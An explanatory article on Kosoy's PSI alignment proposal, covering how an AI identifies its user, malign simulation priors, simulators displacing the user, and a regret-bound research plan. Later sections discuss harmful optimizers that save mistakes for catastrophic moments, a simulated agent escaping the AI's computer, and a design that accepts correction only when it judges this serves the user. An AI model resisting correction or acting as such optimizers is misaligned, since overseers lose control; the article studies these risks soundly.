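In principle, this answers all three questions about watching a person. The detector returns a program, which determines what the person would do in situations that never arise. The boundary goes wherever it makes the program score well as an agent, so nobody has to decide in advance whether it lies at the retina or the cortex. Because the AI looks for a computation anywhere in the universe, its goal does not refer to the sensors through which it learns about the user.

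The proposal is still far from being able to identify an actual human. Kosoy doesn't know where the detector would draw the boundary of a person. She suspects that a version of ADAM for metacognitive agents, which can run programs as well as act on the world, would treat some of a person's inner life as input and output.

### Picking out the user

Any realistic universe contains many agents, including other people, animals and perhaps other AIs. PSI relies on cause and effect between programs to find its user among them. One program affects another if its output helps determine whether the other runs or what input the other receives. For example, Alice affects Bob if her choice of action would change what Bob sees.

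The AI also has to find itself, and it uses the same test. For example, to determine whether a hypothesis implies that it will see a red room, the AI considers its own program with a red room as input. It then checks whether the universe the hypothesis describes would differ depending on what the program did next. If so, that universe runs the AI's program in a red room.

Kosoy imagines starting the AI in a room with its user. The user reads everything the AI writes on a screen, and the AI watches the user through a camera. What the AI writes quickly affects the user, and the user's reaction quickly affects the AI. Early in the AI's history, no other agent would have such a fast, direct feedback loop with it. A neighbour might hear about the AI's answers and respond, but the response would take longer to reach the AI and carry less information.

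The AI counts every agent whose loop is tight enough to pass a fixed threshold, and keeps the hypothesis only if there is exactly one. If it instead chose the agent with the tightest loop, a simulator with a slightly tighter loop might take the user's place.

Under this rule, if a colleague sat beside the user and read the same screen, both might pass the threshold, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to make sure the room contained no other agents and carefully choose ADAM's own threshold, the score at which a program counts as an agent. Nobody has yet worked out either threshold.

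### Using only the user's past

As in PreDCA, the AI considers only the user's values from before it began to affect them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The causal analysis that picks out the user also identifies when the AI began to affect them.

The AI can look only at the past and still find the user's policy, because the program that ran then also determines how the user would respond to later situations. Several programs may fit the same past, and Kosoy expects to choose among them by simplicity.

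A reader of Soto's summary of PreDCA pointed out that nobody has direct access to the past. An AI would have to rely on evidence such as photographs or things someone had bought for their house, and others could destroy or fake that evidence. Soto answered that destroying or faking it would leave physical traces, and a sufficiently capable AI could use them to work out what had happened. An AI that couldn't do this would probably understand the world too poorly to be very dangerous, and people could easily turn it off.

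The reader asked whether anyone could put a limit on how much information an event such as an explosion would destroy beyond recovery. Soto had no such limit and agreed that the question deserved more thought. His argument is stronger against forgery than against destruction, because no amount of intelligence can recover information that no longer exists.

The way PSI chooses its policy makes the problem somewhat less serious. If the surviving evidence fits several different pasts, the AI keeps a hypothesis for each and looks for a policy that does well across them. Lost evidence would therefore tend to produce a compromise between the people the user might have been. The AI also has no motive to tamper with the evidence, because its success within each hypothesis depends on what the user actually wanted, which forging a photograph wouldn't change.

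## Why might it be safe, and what could go wrong?

Kosoy counts an AI as approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. She reaches this criterion by imagining a user choosing which AI to run. The user can only choose based on the beliefs they have, so the rational choice is the AI that does best according to those beliefs.

An AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still end up with more accurate ones, because a person's beliefs, in this sense, include how they would respond to new evidence. Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that their well is clean. The AI tests the water with a kit that is right 95% of the time, and the result is positive for contamination. The AI starts from the user's 90% and lowers its estimate that the well is clean to about 32%. The user would have accepted this reasoning in advance,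 so the AI serves them by their own standards when it warns them not to drink.

Kosoy uses the term "axiological alignment" for a match between the AI's goal and the user's utility function. This is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment, meaning that the AI has the right objective. She uses "epistemic alignment" for a match between the AI's beliefs and the user's. She argues that this implies inner alignment, meaning that the learning process doesn't produce another agent inside the AI with harmful goals of its own. A learning algorithm chooses among hypotheses, and a hypothesis can contain an agent. If the AI's starting beliefs were far from the user's, it might settle on a hypothesis the user would never have endorsed and act on it.

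PSI does not automatically meet the requirement about beliefs, because in its simplest version the AI weighs hypotheses by its own prior. Kosoy therefore needs a separate argument that this prior and the user's would lead to similar conclusions.

### What kind of agent is the user?

To infer the user's goals, PSI has to model the user as some kind of agent. A Cartesian user would have goals about their own actions and observations, while a physicalist user would have goals about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy has not settled which model fits people, and considers three designs.

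| Model of the user | Design of the AI | Main difficulty in 2023 | What remains without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physicalist | People's values would have to obey the monotonicity principle | People may not be physicalist agents |
| Cartesian | "Transcartesian", with the user in a privileged position | Kosoy had only an early sketch | The same |
| Cartesian | Physicalist | The AI would ignore the user's wish that some computations not run | Someone has to translate goals about observations into goals about computations |

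Under the monotonicity principle, an agent could never prefer that fewer computations run, which was an objection to both designs with a physicalist AI. The new bridge transform of 2025 removes that objection, but others remain. Kosoy doubts that people are physicalist agents, partly because they took so long to accept that Earth has no special place in the universe and are still confused by free will and quantum physics. This is fairly weak evidence, since people could be confused about physics and still have physicalist values on reflection.

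Soto raised a different problem. IBP gives no meaning to the number of identical copies of a computation, but users may have moral intuitions that depend on it. For example, someone might think it's worse for two identical people to suffer than for one. A physicalist AI couldn't represent this view, even without monotonicity.

In the transcartesian design, each hypothesis includes a map from the state of the universe to the user's actions and observations, and the actions must be the ones the user's program would choose. The AI pursues a goal defined over the user's history, which doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle. In the basic version, this goal depends on what the user observes, which brings back the problem of pleasant illusions. Kosoy suggests extending the design to goals about things the user doesn't see.

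A transcartesian AI could also come to believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would reject. Kosoy doesn't regard this as misalignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. That follows from her criterion, but it means an aligned AI and its user could both be badly wrong.

### How simulators could exploit a simplicity prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that a prior favouring short programs could put an AI under the influence of simulators who may not exist in its universe. A program that predicts an agent's observations has to compute a universe and then locate the agent's data within it. Locating the data can take many bits, because the program has to specify one camera on one planet in an entire universe.

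A civilization in another universe with simple laws might want to influence other universes. It could simulate many of them from the viewpoint of whoever makes the important decisions. A program that computes this civilization's universe and reads off one of the simulations would also predict the agent's observations. The program may need fewer bits to locate those observations, because the civilization would already have singled out the decision-makers.

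Suppose the true hypothesis takes 400 bits to describe the universe and 200 to locate the data, while the simulation hypothesis takes 420 and 170. The simulation hypothesis is 10 bits shorter in total, so it gets about 1,000 times the weight. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until the simulators interfere, so the AI can't use evidence to tell them apart before then. At a crucial moment, the AI might do what it thinks the simulators want, even if it is in the real universe, where they have no power.

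In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions that would have to hold. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a late date takes more bits. The simulators must care about universes they can't reach and have enormous computing power. The AI must also be able to work out what they want. The former sceptic guesses that the problem probably doesn't arise in practice.

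Each crucial moment that passes without interference should also count as evidence against the simulation hypothesis. The essay quotes Wei Dai's reply that the simulators could end each simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy. The simulations would then keep their combined weight.

A reader of the essay suggested that an agent could defeat the simulators by refusing to do what they want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another replied that the agent has to use the beliefs under attack to work out what situation it is in.

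Physicalism removes one of the simulators' advantages. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe without having to locate the agent's data, so simulators gain nothing by making the data easier to find. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a related example. A Cartesian agent takes seriously the idea that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour, because pixels are simple objects in its terms. The rule is extremely complicated when stated in terms of fundamental physics. Simulators could still get a high weight, however, if their own universe had simpler laws than ours.

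### Would the AI and its user agree?

Kosoy's main defence is that the user would take the simulation hypotheses as seriously as the AI does. Her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is that two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture is informal, partly because IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs" has to be defined by how the agents behave.

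She argues for the conjecture using an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice is much more influential than Bob, so simulators have more reason to simulate what she sees. If both are Cartesian agents, Alice will assign a higher probability to being in a simulation than Bob will. Even if both believe they are being simulated, they may imagine different simulators, each interested in a different person.

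If the AI and the user in PSI are both physicalist agents, simulators who want to reproduce the AI's experience also have to simulate the user, because the AI observes the user closely. The user regards any running copy of their program as themselves, so they expect to be in this simulation too. Both therefore give a similar weight to the hypothesis that they are in such a simulation.

The argument assumes that the user is a physicalist agent, though Kosoy considers it unclear whether this is true. It also assumes that the two priors are similar. She hopes they differ only about as much as two measures of simplicity based on different programming languages. A difference of 20 bits would change the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of about a million, but twenty independent observations, each favouring the truth by two to one, would make up for it.

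Kosoy acknowledges that an AI could make an irreversible mistake before it had learned enough, though she thinks this may not be critical. Simulation hypotheses are harder to deal with because they predict the same observations as the true hypothesis until the simulators interfere. Before then, shared evidence wouldn't correct a difference between the AI's and the user's priors. Kosoy suggests that PSI might have to make more use of the user's inferred prior, which would address this problem directly.

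The assumption of shared evidence conflicts with the purpose of PSI. A superimitator needs some advantage over its user, and an AI that reads a million documents overnight has a great deal of evidence the user lacks. Kosoy's criterion lets the AI add this evidence to the user's starting beliefs, but her conjecture covers only agents who share most of their evidence.

### Could a simulator take the user's place?

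PSI identifies the user as the only agent whose loop of cause and effect with the AI is tight enough to pass a threshold. In 2022, Soto suggested that a simulator might form a tighter loop than the user. The simulator could slow the simulation, read the AI's output before the simulated user did, and respond by slightly changing what the AI perceives.

Under Kosoy's rule, this would not make the simulator the user, because the AI discards a hypothesis if the simulator and the user both pass the threshold. Soto then asked whether a simulator could get inside the threshold while pushing the user outside it. Kosoy said it could not, because the simulation has to match what the AI would see in the real world, or the evidence will refute it. So it must include the AI and the user responding to each other, which keeps the user's loop intact.

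Soto pointed out that a simulator could alter details of the surroundings that the AI was unsure of, such as parts of the user's brain, so that information took longer to pass between the user and the AI. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave the user within the threshold. This is a good answer as long as the designers leave some margin when they set the threshold.

She was more concerned about a simulation that contained only a coarse version of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator might then be the only agent within the threshold, and the AI would adopt the simulator's goals. This case also undermines the Alice and Bob argument, because the real user would not recognize the crude copy as themselves and would therefore not expect to be in that simulation.

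Kosoy proposed letting coarse agents count as possible users. However, a more permissive detector might find extra agents in the real room, such as a pet or another AI system, and the AI would then discard the true hypothesis. Alternatively, this change might be unnecessary if anything able to pass for the user must itself be an agent with similar goals, but nobody has proved this.

Soto doubted that any procedure could exclude every such attack, given how many there are. Kosoy answered that cryptographers have proved that some protocols resist every possible attack if certain assumptions hold. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a similar theorem. Cryptographers can prove these theorems because they define precisely what an attacker can do, but PSI has no such definition yet.

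### Harmful optimizers in an imperfect search

PSI specifies which policy is best, but a real AI would have to find a good policy through an imperfect search. A commenter on Soto's summary of PreDCA worried that this search could produce harmful optimizers, which are parts of the search process that persist because they steer it in ways that preserve them.

Soto first answered that an imperfect search would make the AI less capable, and that its mistakes would be more like random noise than the pursuit of a harmful goal. The commenter replied that selection within the search could push the mistakes in a consistent direction, and Soto conceded the point. The commenter concluded that PreDCA solved inner alignment by assuming a future theory of learning would supply the necessary guarantees. Soto also found the solution underwhelming as stated, because its central piece was missing.

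Kosoy wants to find an algorithm with known guarantees, such as a bound on regret. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for whichever hypothesis is true. She believes deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, has guarantees that nobody has yet identified. Researchers could work out what they are and modify the method, or devise a different algorithm. She is cautiously optimistic because the theory has already made progress and because it is easier to look for an algorithm when you know exactly what property it needs.

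This is more a research plan than an answer to the objection, and the type of guarantee matters. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader noted that the total error of a predictor based on short programs exceeds that of any good predictor in its class by at most the length, in bits, of the good predictor's program. Another reader objected that a harmful optimizer could predict accurately for years and save its errors for when they would do the most damage. If the limit were 300 bits, the predictor could make about 30 mistakes in which it gave something almost certain to happen a probability of only one in a thousand, and one such mistake could be enough for a catastrophe.

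The computations an AI runs while thinking pose a related danger. If the AI wrongly assumed that they had no side effects, it might simulate a harmful agent, which could then escape into the outside world. Kosoy has sketched a design that separates learning from action. A learner with no access to outside observations experiments on a simulator and writes a program for a controller, which interacts with the world. She argues that a harmful agent inside the learner probably couldn't learn how to attack the computer it runs on. This reduces the risk during training, but the controller still runs whatever program the learner produces.

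### Lock-in and corrigibility

Soto also worried that PSI would lock in present values. If a user wanted future generations to make their own decisions, the AI would respect that wish. But it would still learn values from one person's behaviour at one moment in history, and might mistake the biases of the time for values.

Kosoy does not consider lock-in a meaningful concern. She thinks people have reason to pursue what they now value, which can include humanity's long-term flourishing, and have no further duty to keep the future open for its own sake. Soto agreed but thought most effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can, would not. Kosoy's reply is a reasonable answer to the philosophical objection, but it does not address the practical risk that the AI would infer the user's values slightly wrongly and make the error permanent.

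Many researchers would deal with that risk by making the AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Kosoy does not aim for this. She thinks corrigibility is not a very natural concept, which makes it hard to define formally and therefore hard to build. She thinks weak versions, such as a principle of doing no harm, might be feasible.

A superimitator would therefore accept correction only if it judged that doing so served the user's goals. A user's protest would be evidence about what the user wants, so an AI that was unsure of those goals would have reason to listen, but one that was confident and wrong might not. The proposal's safety depends heavily on how accurately ADAM can infer the user's goals.

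### The plan and its progress

Kosoy's plan for getting from the present outline to a working system has four stages, some of which can overlap.

1. Develop the general theory of agents until it has fairly good solutions to the main problems, including limited computing power, guarantees for learning, and goals about things an agent doesn't observe.
2. Turn PSI from an informal model into a rigorous toy model, then into one realistic enough that people could conceivably build it, at least if other AI research stopped and they had a century to work on it.
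3. Answer the questions that lie outside computer science, such as those about human cognition.
4. Build the system, and check that the assumptions behind its guarantees hold in practice.

In 2023, Kosoy placed PSI at the informal start of stage 2 and said that this work should mostly wait until stage 1 was much further along. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

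In a later review of her 2023 post, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the biggest problem with IBP, and therefore with PSI. The 2025 bridge transform removed monotonicity. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the most important remaining task is to define regret for physicalist agents and prove bounds on it. A proof of safety would depend on such bounds. Kosoy also reported progress on metacognitive agents but had not yet published an in-depth analysis.

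Most of the newer results are about learning when no hypothesis describes the world completely. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends a theory of decision-making to models that give a set of possible probability distributions for each decision. In June 2025, Kosoy announced a paper on "ambiguous" learning, in which a learner can give several answers at once. The learner succeeds if at least one answer is right and none is predictably wrong.

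In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options. Each hypothesis only restricts an option's possible outcomes, and an adversary chooses within those restrictions. For a special case with linear restrictions and rewards, they give an efficient algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. They also show that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are very unlikely to exist. They call the work a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment may require. In their setting, a bad choice doesn't restrict later options, so the result doesn't address irreversible mistakes.

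*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment with uncertainty that probabilities could not capture. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, and it doesn't infer anyone's values.

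Kosoy has also renamed the framework, IBP, to Formal Computational Realism, the name used in her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, and the proposal, PSI, to Computational Superimitation. She explains that the framework could count as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it comes with beliefs about computations. The new names do not change the proposal.

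Few outside assessments address PSI itself. The most detailed related critique is still Soto's 2022 critique of PreDCA. One reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 post thought the wider agenda was underrated and suggested that its open problems could be among the main tasks for automated alignment researchers. A commenter replied that the agenda was attractive, but that safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automating research. Neither discussed whether PSI would work.
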